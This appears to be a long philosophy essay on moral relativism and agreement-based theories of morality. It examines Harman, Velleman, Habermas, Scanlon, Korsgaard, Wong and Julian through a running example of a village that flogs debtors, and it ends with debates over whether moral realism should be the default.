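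Harman used the example of cruelty to animals to show that people can differ without being at fault. He thought that a demand not to make animals suffer needlessly applies to a typical middle-class American. He inferred from Richard Brandt's *Hopi Ethics* (1954), a study of the morality of a Native American people, that a typical Hopi accepted no demand that strong, and that this was not due to ignorance or irrationality. He also didn't think that either of them accepted a deeper principle that would explain why Americans, but not the Hopi, must spare animals. He believed there were similar cases within American society, such as professional criminals who would kill for gain without having made any mistake of fact or logic.

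This evidence is thin. An ethnographer can find out whether people condemn hurting animals, but it is much harder to find out what they would condemn if they knew every relevant fact and thought everything through. Harman says only that it seems plausible the Hopi would not change their minds. He concedes that the psychological theories of his day pointed in different directions, and claims only that neither philosophy nor psychology had made a strong case against his view.

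If Harman's argument works, calling an act wrong is a bit like calling someone tall. George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall without any comparison. Similarly, an act may be wrong in relation to one set of moral demands but not another.

Harman is proposing this way of talking, not claiming that everyone already uses it. Many people assume that the same demands apply to everybody, and he proposes that they drop the assumption, as physicists did with mass. Newtonians thought that an object's mass was the same in every frame of reference, and Einstein argued that it wasn't. We still count a Newtonian's judgement about mass as right if it is right relative to a suitable frame, roughly the Newtonian's own. Harman would likewise count an absolutist's moral judgement as right if it is right relative to the morality the absolutist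 accepts.

*What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*, a seminar note apparently by the philosopher Stephen Stich, raises a difficulty for this way of talking about truth. According to the note, Harman also held that moral frameworks are neither true nor false. But on some theories, calling a claim true is just asserting it. Someone whose framework includes the principle that it is wrong to kill animals for food would then have to call that principle true, so she couldn't say that her framework was neither true nor false. Harman therefore needs a theory on which calling a principle true means more than accepting it.

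### The hired killer

In his 1975 paper, Harman uses an example to test the link between demands and acceptance. An employee of Murder, Incorporated is about to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt, and cares nothing for anyone outside the underworld. Harman accepts that we can call the killer a loathsome criminal and urge the police to track him down. But he thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that the killer *ought not* to kill Ortcutt, because that would imply that the killer gives some weight to our moral considerations.

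Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, replies that telling the killer he ought not to kill Ortcutt may be pointless without being improper. A car cannot respond to reasons, so it makes no sense to say that a station wagon ought not to have hit a pedestrian, but the killer can respond to them. If we told him that he ought to kill Ortcutt because it was his job, he would understand and agree, and if that sentence makes sense then so should its denial. Lomasky adds that there might also be good reason to tell someone else that the killer ought not to do it. For example, the listener might hate murder but think that promises must be kept, and wonder whether the killer should honour his contract.

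Harman could drop the charge of misuse and say instead that the judgement is false, because the killer has no reason to spare Ortcutt. But we would believe this only if we already thought that moral demands depend on what a person could be brought to accept. Our reluctance to lecture the killer is therefore weak evidence for Harman's premise.

Harman's conclusion is also narrower than the actual-agreement account. It concerns what people ought to do, and is compatible with saying that Ortcutt's murder would be terrible. On Harman's view, whether a demand applies to someone depends on what that person accepts, or would accept without ignorance and bad reasoning, whatever the rest of the community thinks. If the villagers approve of flogging only because they wrongly believe that it makes debtors repay, a demand to stop may already apply to them. Harman's view is therefore partly a conditional-agreement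 account.

Harman offers some separate support for the idea that morality comes from agreement. Most people think it would be wrong for a doctor to cut up one healthy patient to save five others, so they treat the duty not to harm as stronger than the duty to help. He explains this as the result of an implicit bargain between people of unequal wealth and strength. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong would have to give a lot of help and would need little, so they would agree only to a weaker duty to help.

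Lomasky doubts that the bargain would turn out this way, because self-interested rich people would have no reason to accept even a weak duty of charity. He also repeats Christopher New's point that a strong but poor person might refuse the rule against harm, since he has little to fear from a weak, rich neighbour and could take the neighbour's wealth. Lomasky thinks a theory of individual rights explains the difference between harming and helping better than a bargain does. So the doctor case gives Harman only modest support.

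### Communities that construct different actions

Velleman's relativism begins with what people need to share to live together. In an essay on what he calls "doables", Velleman argues that people act under descriptions, such as "greeting a friend" or "making a promise", which they mostly learn from the people around them. In his view, there is no neutral list of actions from which each community chooses the ones to allow.

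Some of his examples concern small matters. The English "hand" ends at the wrist, while the equivalent Ibo word in south-eastern Nigeria includes the arm up to just below the shoulder. English speakers therefore see a handshake and a grip of the arm as two kinds of greeting, while Ibo speakers see them as cooler and warmer versions of the same one. Other examples bear more directly on morality. The anthropologist Michelle Rosaldo reported that the Ilongot of the Philippines had nothing quite like promising. They swore oaths that named calamities that would befall them if they didn't follow through. When friends didn't turn up to work with her as arranged, they talked about gifts that might soothe her anger, not about broken commitments.

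Velleman concludes that communities with different sets of actions cannot disagree about what is permissible, because to disagree they would need to have the same action in mind. If the Ilongot don't make promises, we can't ask whether they are right about breaking them. On his view, neither community's morality is correct, because the two are not answering the same question.

Velleman presents this argument in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*. In a review of the book, Kauppinen (2015) thinks that there often is a common question. Velleman notes that Russian has one word for an outright lie and another, *vranyo*, which Kauppinen explains as an untruth that the audience is meant to pretend to believe. English has no equivalent of *vranyo*, but English and Russian speakers can still ask whether it is wrong to mislead someone to gain an advantage.

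The same seems true of flogging. English may have no word for what the Sherpa court was doing, but anyone can understand that it left a man crippled, and ask whether people may do that to each other. Velleman's examples show that moral questions can be hard to translate, but not that communities have no moral questions in common.

Velleman also has to explain how customs can give people reasons to act, rather than just being a record of what they do. In the book's title chapter, *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, he compares moral claims to directions. "Washington Square is straight ahead" helps someone walking south on Fifth Avenue. "Washington Square is straight ahead for someone walking south on Fifth Avenue" helps her only if she knows she is doing that. Similarly, "flogging is wrong for the villagers" only reports a fact about them. When a villager says "flogging is wrong", he means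 that it is wrong *for us*, so he expresses the same fact in a form that can guide what he does.

Velleman needs to explain what moves people to do as "we" do, and his answer is the drive to live with others. People who deal with one another have to understand each other quickly, and they can do this only if they mostly feel and act in familiar ways. Velleman thinks this drive gives local reasons their force, much as gravity gives rocks their weight. In a community that admires the rich, someone's wealth is a reason to admire her. A dissenter can dispute this, but he can justify himself only by eventually appealing to something that people there ordinarily value.

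There are limits to what a community could converge on. Velleman points out that all human beings dislike pain, and that people who coordinate tend to settle on arrangements that benefit everyone involved. If one of two rowers slacks off, for example, the boat goes round in circles. He therefore expects every community's customs to be recognisably moral, though he accepts that some may be horrifying.

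Kauppinen objects that showing that something is ordinary doesn't justify it. If the police ordinarily use brutality when they arrest black people, that is exactly what is wrong. A relativist can answer that critics of the police may appeal to other values their community shares. But Kauppinen notes that all criticism would then rest on attitudes the community happens to have, whereas people who give reasons usually hope to convince any reasonable person. The need to be understood also may not require much conformity on particular issues. A villager who refuses to watch the floggings because he pities the debtors is easy to understand. Velleman's theory explains why people who live together need many shared customs, but it explains less well why any particular custom should bind them.

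### Do people from different communities only talk past each other?

If "wrong" means "wrong by our standards", the visitor who calls flogging wrong and the villager who says it isn't could both be telling the truth, just as one person can truthfully say "I'm hungry" and another "I'm not". Yet the visitor and the villager seem to disagree. Harman took this objection from Charles Stevenson, who saw it as evidence for expressivism.

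Harman answers that people who make a moral judgement normally presuppose that their listeners share the relevant morality. So two relativists who argue about whether it is wrong to hurt animals intend to disagree, and they do disagree if they share a morality. If they discover that their moralities differ on this point, they were talking past each other and should stop framing the question that way. A relativist can also disagree with an absolutist if she speaks in relation to a morality the absolutist accepts.

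Velleman concedes more. In his example, the Kikuyu permit female circumcision and the Mbuti forbid it. He says they have a practical disagreement about how to treat young women, but there is no claim that one group accepts and the other denies. That would explain why the visitor and the villagers keep arguing, since they want incompatible things, but not why the visitor thinks the villagers are *mistaken*. Kauppinen adds that it would be odd to say, "Torture is wrong, but it's not wrong for ISIS to torture." If "wrong" meant "wrong for us", this should sound as natural as "It's noon, but it's not noon in Tokyo". The example is a problem for Velleman's account of what people mean, but less of a problem for Harman, who thinks many people do presuppose a universal standard and should stop doing so.

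Other relativists try to preserve the disagreement. Stojanovic describes a theory, based on John MacFarlane's work, in which the visitor and the villager make conflicting claims about the same thing, but the truth of each claim depends on the moral standards of whoever assesses it. Each can then correctly call the other's claim false. But Boghossian, in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention*, agrees with Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva that relativists can never combine a genuine disagreement with two equally valid views.

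Defenders of the actual-agreement account don't need to combine them. They can follow Velleman and deny that the two communities are disagreeing about the same claim. But they then have to say that the visitor hasn't contradicted the villagers, and that is believable only with a strong independent argument.

### Does a shared principle explain why demands differ?

If a demand binds Anna but not Ben, some general principle must explain the difference, and that principle seems to apply to them both. Harman gives the example of an existentialist who says people are subject only to the principles they accept. This existentialist seems to believe in at least one demand on everyone, which is to live by one's own principles.

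Harman replies that the explanation need not be a *moral* principle. The demand applies to Anna but not to Ben because accepting it is rational for her but not for him, perhaps because they started out accepting different things. The only demand that applies to both of them may be to be rational.

Velleman thinks relativists should not concede even this much, because anyone who admits one universal norm will find it hard to explain why there are no universal moral norms. He distinguishes universal norms from *ubiquitous* ones, which hold separately within every community. Suppose people speak Spanish in the remote town of Quintopino. A friend elsewhere who tells you to speak Spanish when you get there is applying a general rule about using the local language. Residents who tell you to speak Spanish *here* need not be applying such a rule. You want them to understand you, and for that you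 need to speak Spanish. Everyone who speaks wants to be understood, so every town has such a requirement, but Velleman thinks none of them derives from a universal requirement.

Harman's reply answers the objection whether or not Velleman's distinction is sound, because a norm of rationality isn't a moral demand. But relativism then depends on what rationality requires. Some philosophers have argued that anyone who rejects a basic moral demand, such as the ban on killing, must be ignorant or irrational. Harman finds their arguments unconvincing. If one of them succeeded, his premise about acceptance would no longer prevent that demand from applying to everyone, including the hired killer.

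### Does making an agreement already require values?

Harman compared moralities to versions of football, in which the same tackle may deserve a penalty under one set of rules and not under another. Baghramian and Coliva, whom Boghossian quotes, think this comparison fails because people can invent football without any prior idea of it, but to negotiate about what is right or wrong, they must already understand words like "good" and "evil" and know how to apply them. If they are right, values can't come entirely from agreements.

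Boghossian criticizes relativism, but he defends Harman on this point. He points out that people can establish a moral norm without discussing it, by punishing those who do a certain thing, teaching children not to do it, and encouraging anger and resentment towards anyone who does. Language must have begun in a similar way, since people couldn't have used words to agree on what the first words would mean.

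He also argues that people could have moral concepts without yet having any moral beliefs. On his view, understanding "wrong" means knowing that it expresses a distinctive kind of criticism, tied to blame and resentment. Someone can know this and still wonder whether it is wrong to torture people for fun. Boghossian takes this to be the real lesson of Moore's open question argument. So even if people needed the concept of wrongness before they could agree on anything, they could still use it to condemn whatever they liked. And if evolution had given everyone a few moral beliefs in advance, that wouldn't make those beliefs objectively true. Harman would only have to admit that some moral norms come from human nature and not from agreement.

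Boghossian's replies show that a community could establish moral norms without already having any, but not why anyone should comply with them, so the objection can be restated. If two people agree to meet, each ought to turn up only if people ought to keep their agreements, and a further agreement can't establish that duty without raising the same question again. Harman can avoid this regress because he treats acceptance as an intention rather than a promise. Someone who intends to live by a rule and breaks it without changing her mind is inconsistent, whether or not she owes anyone anything. But this gives a reason to comply only to people who have the intention, or who would have it if they were better informed and reasoned well. A moneylender who has never intended to spare debtors, and whom no facts or reasoning would persuade to do so, is therefore under no demand to spare them, even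 if the rest of the village has agreed to stop the floggings.

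## Accounts that set conditions on agreement

On the actual-agreement account, a villager who condemns the floggings is mistaken if her village accepts no standard against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why her society's standards should have any authority over her. If people bargained their way to those standards, as Harman thought, a few powerful villagers, such as the moneylenders, may have dictated the terms. Poorer villagers may have been prudent to accept those terms, but that doesn't obviously give the terms moral authority. If the standards are instead those that reasonable, well-informed villagers would accept, it isn't clear why reasonable, well-informed outsiders don't count.

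Philosophers who hold conditional-agreement accounts try to say what kind of agreement could bind her.

### Free discussion among everyone affected

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that moral norms must survive argument among the people who would live under them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he thought genuine argument has rules: anyone able to speak and act may take part, everyone may question or introduce any claim and express their own needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. In the later version of his main principle, known as (U), a norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept how its general observance would foreseeably affect each person's interests and values.

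Kant proposed a test that people could carry out alone, by asking whether they could will their own rule as a law for everyone. Habermas (1998) objected that Kant assumed each of us can imagine everyone else's situation, which is doubtful when people live very different lives. A moneylender who imagines a flogging may picture a few painful minutes without realising that a debtor who can't lift a plough for a month will lose the next harvest too.

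Showing that flogging meets Habermas's condition would take a discussion, not just a vote, among debtors, lenders and people who may need to borrow later. Debtors would have to be free to object without fear that nobody would lend to them again, and the participants would need to know the alternatives, such as handing over part of the next harvest. But no actual discussion can include everyone, so somebody would have to speak for the children who will inherit the debts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that once participants can speak for absent people, a real dialogue differs little from one person's careful thought experiment. A real discussion could still correct mistakes like the moneylender's, but it would be fallible evidence of what people would agree to in an ideal discussion, which nobody can hold.

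In "Rightness versus Truth", an essay in *Truth and Justification* (2003), Habermas held that a moral norm is right if everyone would accept it under ideal conditions. He did not extend this to claims about an independent world. Even if everyone agreed after an ideal discussion that the village well was clean, the water might be poisoned. On his view, an ideal agreement on a moral norm could not be mistaken in this way, because there are no moral facts outside the discussion that could show it to be wrong.

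For Habermas, moral rightness is therefore only analogous to truth. *El estatuto de la verdad moral en la ética del discurso* (Gil Martín, 2022) treats this analogy as central to his theory. It says that Habermas's later version of the analogy sets moral constructivism, the view that people construct moral norms, against kinds of ethical realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Habermas never explains what the analogy rests on.

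### Principles no one could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon defends a view called contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. He asks what people could reasonably *reject*, not what they could accept, partly because people might accept mistreatment even in a free discussion. For example, a debtor who has come to think that he deserves to suffer might accept flogging.

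We apply the test by comparing the objections that people in different positions could make to a principle and to its alternatives. A debtor can object that a principle permitting flogging exposes him to pain, humiliation and lost work. A moneylender can object to a ban because he may lose his money, and a poor villager can object because lenders may stop lending to her. If making debtors hand over part of their next harvest would protect lenders nearly as well, the debtor's objection looks by far the strongest.

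Scanlon compares these objections one person at a time, so a hundred lenders can't outweigh the debtor's objection by adding up their small losses. Christine Korsgaard also rejects adding across people, because she thinks the sum of what is good for you and what is good for me isn't good for anyone.

Economists and doctors could supply much of the evidence this test needs, but they couldn't say which objections are reasonable. A survey couldn't settle that either, since debtors may accept what they could reasonably reject, and lenders may object without good reason. Critics therefore suspect that the agreement doesn't help explain why anything is bad. If flogging is bad, they say, it is bad because of what it does to the debtor, and his right to reject it only follows from that. Scanlon would answer that flogging is wrong because nobody can justify it to the debtor, and that the pain explains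 why nobody can.

### Reasons that people share

Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, contrasts two ways in which one person's pain might matter to everyone. On the view she calls Objective Realism, pain would be bad even if no creature could respond to reasons. On her own view, a person's pain is bad for everyone because it is bad for that person, and because other people's relation to that person makes his or her reasons count for them too.

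Korsgaard builds on an argument of Nagel's to explain how one person's reasons come to count for others. Ayars illustrates Nagel's argument with a broken toe in *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons*. If I stand on your broken toe, you resent it as well as dislike it, which implies that you think I have a reason to move my foot. Similarly, a debtor might ask the moneylender how he would like being flogged. Korsgaard thinks the moneylender would have to admit he would resent it. He would then be claiming that his objection gives other people a reason to stop simply because he is a person, so he must accept that the debtor's objection gives him a reason to stop too.

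The moneylender can resist by sincerely saying that he too would deserve a flogging if he failed to pay, or by regarding his own resentment as mere anger that gives nobody else a reason. To block the second reply, Korsgaard argued in later work that reasons are public by nature, so nobody can have purely private ones. De Maagt (2018), in *Korsgaard’s Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, agrees with the many critics of this argument but finds another in her work that doesn't depend on it.

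Korsgaard also takes from Kant the test that we must not treat people in ways to which they could not possibly consent. Force, coercion and deception fail the test because they leave the victim no chance to consent. Flogging appears to fail it too, especially if the village flogs one debtor to frighten the others. But taking part of his harvest against his will also requires force, as does nearly every other way of enforcing a debt. To avoid condemning them all, a defender of the test would probably have to ask whether debtors could consent to the *rule* when they borrow. We would then need to know whether they understood the penalty and had any other way to feed their families.

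Even a debtor's actual consent might not settle whether he is wronged. Korsgaard discusses Bernard Williams's story of a traveller called Jim, whose hosts will shoot twenty captives unless he shoots one himself. She thinks the captives' wishes matter. If one of them tells Jim to go ahead, Jim doesn't, roughly speaking, treat him as a mere means, but the captive has still suffered a wrong in the wider world. Similarly, a debtor might ask for a flogging because he would otherwise lose his land. His consent would change what happens between him and the man who flogs him, but the village might still wrong him by leaving him only those two options.

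### What morality is for

David Wong thinks that the purposes of morality limit which moralities can be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that morality has to promote both cooperation and individual flourishing, given what human beings need and how self-interested they are. For instance, any plausible morality will include some form of reciprocity, the practice of returning good for good. But the limits are broad enough that different societies may stay within them in different ways, often by ranking the same values differently. Wong calls this view pluralistic relativism, and he denies that a morality has authority in a society merely because people there accept it.

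David Copp's theory is similar but allows less variety among moral codes. He thinks a moral code is justified in a society if rationality would require the society to choose it, and that the rational choice depends mainly on basic needs that every society shares. He expects justified codes to protect things like physical survival, self-respect and friendship.

Wong's condition is the easiest to investigate. Researchers could compare villages that flog debtors with villages that don't, and find out whether flogging makes people repay, whether lenders offer more credit because of it, and whether debtors can still work and keep their self-respect afterwards. If flogging crippled people and didn't improve lending, it would be hard to defend on Wong's view. If it improved lending but humiliated debtors, the evidence alone wouldn't show how to balance cooperation against flourishing. Wong would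 let the village settle some cases of this kind by its own values.

### Authority that people grant one another

Julian calls his own theory Intersubjectivism, and he begins with psychology. People care a great deal about what others think of them. They want esteem, which depends on being better than others at something, and they also want respect, which they think others owe them simply as persons. If you trip and drop your pizza in a puddle, you will be disappointed. If a passerby slaps it out of your hands and laughs, you will also resent her, and the insult will probably bother you more than losing the pizza.

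Julian thinks resentment like this is part of the practice of holding one another accountable. He argues that we create moral authority by granting it to one another, much as two people create a friendship by how they think of and treat each other.

It doesn't follow that whatever people agree on is true, and Julian explicitly denies that it is. Self-deception, selfishness, bad inferences and factual errors can lead people to false moral beliefs, even ones that everyone shares. The villagers may hold one another accountable in ways that give morality its authority and still be wrong to approve of flogging.

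To apply the theory, we would need to know whether the village treats debtors as people who can make claims on others. If a debtor can, for example, demand an explanation from a moneylender and expect an apology when the ledger is wrong, he could argue that flogging is inconsistent with the respect his neighbours already think they owe him. But his silence wouldn't show that he accepts the practice. Julian notes that people may fail to demand respect because doing so is dangerous, or because they have learned to see themselves as inferior.

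### Are the conditions themselves moral?

An objectivist can ask why the village's agreement should count only if debtors have an equal voice. If silencing them would be wrong whatever anyone thought, then at least one moral truth doesn't depend on agreement. If equal voice isn't a moral requirement, it is just one way of running a discussion. A discussion in which only moneylenders spoke might reach a different result, and preferring either result would seem arbitrary.

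Habermas hoped to avoid this dilemma by deriving (U) from the rules of argument and a minimal idea of what it means to justify a norm. He thought that people who deny those rules while arguing contradict what they are doing, like someone who says "It is raining but I don't believe it". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly anyone thinks the derivation works, and Habermas kept adding stronger premises. Seyla Benhabib, an early critic, proposed adding two openly moral premises, universal respect and "egalitarian reciprocity".

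Rules of argument might not be enough, because people can refuse to argue. A moneylender who wants to convince a debtor must let him answer, but he can send for the magistrate instead. Habermas would reply that nobody can opt out of communication altogether, because societies depend on it. That seems true, but the moneylender can talk honestly with his neighbours and still refuse to discuss flogging with his debtors.

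Stephen Darwall, whose work influenced Julian, starts from demands instead of arguments. Korsgaard (2007) explains his view in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*: anyone who makes a demand and expects the other person to take it as a reason has already made recognisably moral commitments. This fits the moneylender better, since he thinks the debtor *owes* him the money and doesn't regard his demand as a mere threat. He therefore treats the debtor as someone who can recognise reasons and answer for what he does. But the moneylender might accept all this and still conclude that a debtor who ignores a good reason deserves a flogging, so something more would have to rule that out.

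A better reply is that a condition can be moral without being objective. Julian says he isn't trying to derive morality from something non-moral. He could accept that equal respect is a moral condition and add that its authority also comes from our practice of granting it. An objectivist who assumes that every moral condition is independent of such practices has assumed what is in dispute. This reply removes the contradiction, but it makes the condition as contingent as the practice. If a village had never extended equal respect to debtors, Julian would need something else in its practices to explain why it should.

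Wong can instead answer the dilemma by denying that non-moral conditions are arbitrary. People can't choose to stop needing food, cooperation or some control over their lives, so a morality that serves those needs is less arbitrary than one that serves the moneylenders. However, a village might serve most people's needs well by sacrificing a few debtors. If Wong's conditions exclude this because *everyone's* flourishing counts, he has to explain why it counts, and equal concern for everyone looks like a moral idea.

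Scanlon can avoid circularity by using reasons that don't already assume a moral judgment. A debtor can object to flogging because it hurts and stops him working, without first claiming that it is wrong. But Scanlon believes that facts about reasons don't depend on our attitudes. If so, whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle doesn't ultimately depend on people's moral attitudes or practices. His contractualism would then come close to objectivism as defined here, and an objectivist could accept his test as the right account of wrongness.

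### Importance, contingency and authority over those who refuse

Conditional accounts can allow that a lone villager who objects to flogging is right. A moneylender who rejects a *ban* on flogging is a harder case. If a norm is valid only when everyone joins in accepting it, his refusal seems to make the ban invalid, so nobody can say that he is mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher McMahon raises this objection to Habermas's idea of a collective judgement. The objection is weaker if each person judges separately what everyone could accept, because the moneylender can then judge badly. It also has little force against Scanlon, who doesn't count unreasonable refusals, but Scanlon's account then depends entirely on what counts as reasonable.

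Julian faces a similar problem because he thinks people create moral authority by granting it. He considers three reasons to think morality must rest on something firmer: moral norms matter far more than the rules of basketball, we can't change them by agreement, and they seem to bind people who reject them.

He answers that morality is important because mutual respect makes moral relationships possible, and taking part in them is part of what makes us persons. This explains well enough why morality could matter so much to us even if people created it.

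Julian admits that moral relationships are contingent, since human beings might have evolved differently or not at all, in which case there would have been no such relationships. But he thinks creatures like us couldn't give them up without abandoning our nature, so morality is practically necessary for us. This shows at most that we must have moral relationships with *some* people. In his own example, a racist slave-owner in the American South has normal moral relationships with white people. Moneylenders might likewise respect one another and disregard debtors, without any threat to their own status as persons.

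On authority, Julian replies that most disrespect is local. A sexist or racist usually shares many moral commitments with the people he mistreats and relies on false beliefs to exclude them, so they can show him that he is making a mistake by his own standards. For example, if a moneylender thinks that debtors are lazy, and then learns that hail destroyed their crops, the debtors can appeal to his belief that nobody should suffer for bad luck. Julian also points out that people all around us already treat one another as owed respect, so we needn't worry that moral authority covers only a few people.

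These replies work less well against someone who excludes others without any mistake of fact or reasoning. Julian says that a person who systematically refuses mutual accountability is failing to be a person. He thinks the people the slave-owner enslaves might reasonably be torn between addressing him as a person and treating him as a monster with power over their lives. This may describe their predicament accurately, but it doesn't explain what makes the slave-owner's conduct wrong if he will never grant them any standing. Julian could say that the enslaved people and everyone who respects them still have the authority to condemn him, but his theory would then need to explain how that authority binds a man who has never granted it.

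### Animals and young children

A villager may beat his ox as hard as the magistrate's man beats a debtor, but the ox can't join a discussion, reject a principle or demand an apology. Habermas's participants could speak for it, as they do for the unborn, and Scanlon considers letting trustees object on behalf of animals. But a trustee needs some reason to count the ox's pain as an objection. If the pain itself is the reason, it seems to matter before there is any agreement or relationship between persons. Scanlon can accept this, since he thinks we have reason to prevent pain in any creature, whether or not we owe that creature a justification.

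Animal pain is awkward for Korsgaard's 1993 account, which traces all value to the claims that human beings make on one another. She notes that if pain is bad in itself, as Nagel sometimes suggests, then animals' pain would be bad even in a world where no creature could think about reasons. She uses this to show that Nagel's position isn't fully consistent, because he also says that reasons exist only for creatures who can think about what they should do. But an objectivist may accept the result, because it allows animal and human pain to be bad for the same reason.

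Julian limits his theory to claims between persons. If a bear takes your pizza, he says, it would be a mistake to resent it, because a bear can't understand a demand for respect. Young children can't fully understand one either, and he suggests that we make moral claims on them partly to teach them to become persons. This explains why bears and toddlers don't owe us what adults do, but it doesn't explain what we owe them. Julian accepts that we may have duties to both, which a complete theory would have to explain. He suspects that different parts of morality may have different sources, in which case mutual respect could explain why flogging the debtor is wrong without explaining why beating the ox is.

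## Who has to prove what

Objectivists have trouble explaining what makes something bad apart from everyone's attitudes, and intersubjectivists have trouble explaining why an agreement should bind people who reject it. If neither side can complete its case, it matters which view we should hold in the meantime. In a criminal trial, the accused goes free unless the prosecution proves the charge. The philosophers Dare and Kingsbury describe a common belief that reasoned argument nearly always works like this: one party must prove its claim, or the opposing view wins by default. Several objectivists think their view wins by default.

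### The case for objectivism as the default

Jonathan Dancy, David McNaughton and David Brink all argued for this in the 1980s, under the name of moral realism. Dancy argued that we seem to experience actions as having moral properties, such as cruelty, and should accept that they have them unless we find some reason not to. Brink compared ethics with science. People begin by believing in the external world and in the unobservable things that well-confirmed theories mention, and they give up these beliefs only when persuaded by strong objections. He thought people also begin as realists about ethics, and should remain realists unless the view turns out to have unacceptable commitments.

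Presumptive arguments try to show that objectivism should be the starting point because moral thought and talk appear to assume it. McNaughton called this presumption "a starting point for an argument, not a conclusion", but he also thought that realists need only rebut the arguments against realism to make their case. If he is right, objectivists who can answer Mackie's complaint about the strangeness of objective values need no further evidence that such values exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that realists who only answer objections show that their view might be true without giving any evidence that it is.

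Some of their opponents have accepted the burden anyway. Mackie wrote that his error theory needed "very solid support" because it conflicts with common sense. He may have conceded too much, because it is hard to find a general rule that puts the burden on him. Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, considers rules that assign the burden according to a claim's form, the degree of belief in it, or its consequences, and concludes that none of them works. A rule about form might favour Mackie. Loeb (2007), in *The Argument from Moral Experience*, remarks that one might have expected the burden to fall on whoever claims that something exists. So if objectivism is the default, something specific to morality must make it so.

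### What moral practice appears to assume

Sinclair (2012), in *The Pretensions of Moral Realism*, divides presumptive arguments into three steps:

1. Moral practice has a certain appearance.
2. Only realism can vindicate that appearance.
3. The appearance needs vindicating.

Morality appears objective in how moral experience feels, how people talk, and what they take for granted. A visitor who sees a flogging may feel that the badness is in the flogging itself rather than in her own reaction. She says "flogging is wrong" with the same grammar as "flogging is noisy". She also assumes that moral questions have correct answers, that she might be mistaken about them, and that she can give reasons for her opinions. Vindicating one of these features means showing that people are justified in continuing a practice that has it.

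Sinclair uses "realism" for the view that moral judgements represent a moral reality and that this reality exists. He leaves open whether this reality depends on anyone's attitudes, so an intersubjectivist who believes in moral facts can be a realist. Most of the features he lists therefore don't help us choose between objectivism and intersubjectivism. For example, claims about the law also have ordinary grammar, and people give reasons for them and get them wrong.

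The kind of independence that people assume badness has could support objectivism. If flogging seems bad to the visitor whatever *she* thinks, that fits either view, since even the price of a diamond doesn't depend on what one buyer thinks. Objectivists need it to seem bad whatever *anyone* thinks. McNaughton believes it does, saying that we take the truth of a moral judgement to be independent of facts about the judge or her community. This would count against the actual-agreement account. To count against conditional accounts, badness would also have to seem independent of what well-informed people with an equal voice would accept, and it is doubtful that anyone's experience is so specific. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Is either moral realism or moral anti-realism more intuitive than the other?* says that common sense clearly conflicts with the idea that each person's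 opinions fix what is right for them, but may not conflict with the idea that an impartial and fully informed spectator's opinions do.

Sinclair doubts that the way morality appears to people includes any philosophical theory. An ordinary bus passenger will agree that torturing people for fun is wrong, but Sinclair expects her to be silent and confused if you ask whether her judgement is true because it corresponds to a distinctively moral state of the world. Loeb adds that the grammar of moral claims is weak evidence of objectivity, because people use the same grammar to say that chocolate is better than vanilla, and hardly anyone thinks there are objective facts about that.

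Franzén (2024), in *The presumption of realism*, argues that language even points the other way. We can say that Karl finds a dish tasty, but it sounds odd to say that he finds it vegetarian, because whether it contains meat doesn't depend on how it strikes him. "Karl finds it wrong to eat meat" sounds fine, so "wrong" behaves like "tasty". Franzén thinks English speakers can miss how common this is because they use "think" for both kinds of opinion. Swedish has a separate verb, *tycka*, for opinions such as that a dish is tasty. In film and television subtitles where someone thinks that something is immoral, Franzén found that Swedish translators had used *tycka* in 11 of 15 cases. The French results were less clear, with translators choosing *trouver* ("find") in 14 of 40 cases and *penser* ("think") in 12.

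If Franzén is right, Brink's comparison with science fails, since nobody says they find electrons smaller than protons. But this evidence doesn't favour the actual-agreement account either. On that account, badness is like illegality, and "Karl finds it illegal to park here" sounds odd unless Karl is a judge. The use of "find" suggests that moral judgements involve a personal point of view, which fits expressivism or subjectivism better than the view that badness depends on what a village accepts.

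### Whether only realists can justify the practice

Sinclair objects to the second step, arguing that realists underestimate their rivals, especially expressivists. People who live together need to influence one another's attitudes, and Sinclair thinks they express moral attitudes for this purpose. They could instead shun each other or go to court, but it is quicker to say "that's wrong", which signals that they are prepared to take such steps. According to Sinclair, realists overlook this purpose when they suppose, as they tend to, that there is nothing to argue about if moral judgements express attitudes. On the expressivist view, the visitor and the villager disagree because he approves of flogging, she disapproves, and at least one of them wants to change the other's mind. She can offer him reasons by mentioning facts that might change his attitude, such as how much work a debtor misses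 after a flogging.

Sinclair doesn't assess every expressivist explanation of moral language. He argues that he doesn't have to, because anyone who claims that *only* realism can justify moral practice must show that all the alternatives fail. This is a fair criticism of the presumptive argument, but expressivists still have a good deal to explain, including how we can say "If flogging is wrong, the magistrate should resign" without condemning flogging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such sentences as a major problem for Ayer's version of expressivism.

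Intersubjectivists don't have this problem, since "If flogging is illegal, the magistrate should resign" is an ordinary sentence about a fact that people created. They have more difficulty with the assumption that we might be wrong. On the actual-agreement account, the villagers can be mistaken about particular cases, but they can't all be wrong to accept their basic standards. If people ordinarily assume that they could be, the account can't vindicate that assumption. Conditional accounts can, because a village may accept standards that it would drop if better informed.

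Some realists make a weaker claim, that their rivals can justify moral practice but only in an unnatural way. Sinclair asks what "unnatural" means here. If it means that realism is the theory people most readily adopt when they start to reflect, they may do so only because they met it first or found it easiest to understand, and neither would make it more likely to be true.

### Whether the practice needs justifying

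Loeb rejects the third step. He thinks realists benefit from an ambiguity when they say a theory must "make sense of" moral practice. We need to explain why people argue about right and wrong as they do, but we needn't show that they are *right* to do it. Prayer is directed at God, but this doesn't show that God exists. Similarly, even if moral inquiry aims to discover objective facts, there may be none. Error theorists hold that people aren't justified in assuming that there are such facts, so requiring every theory to justify that assumption would rule out error theory without an argument against it.

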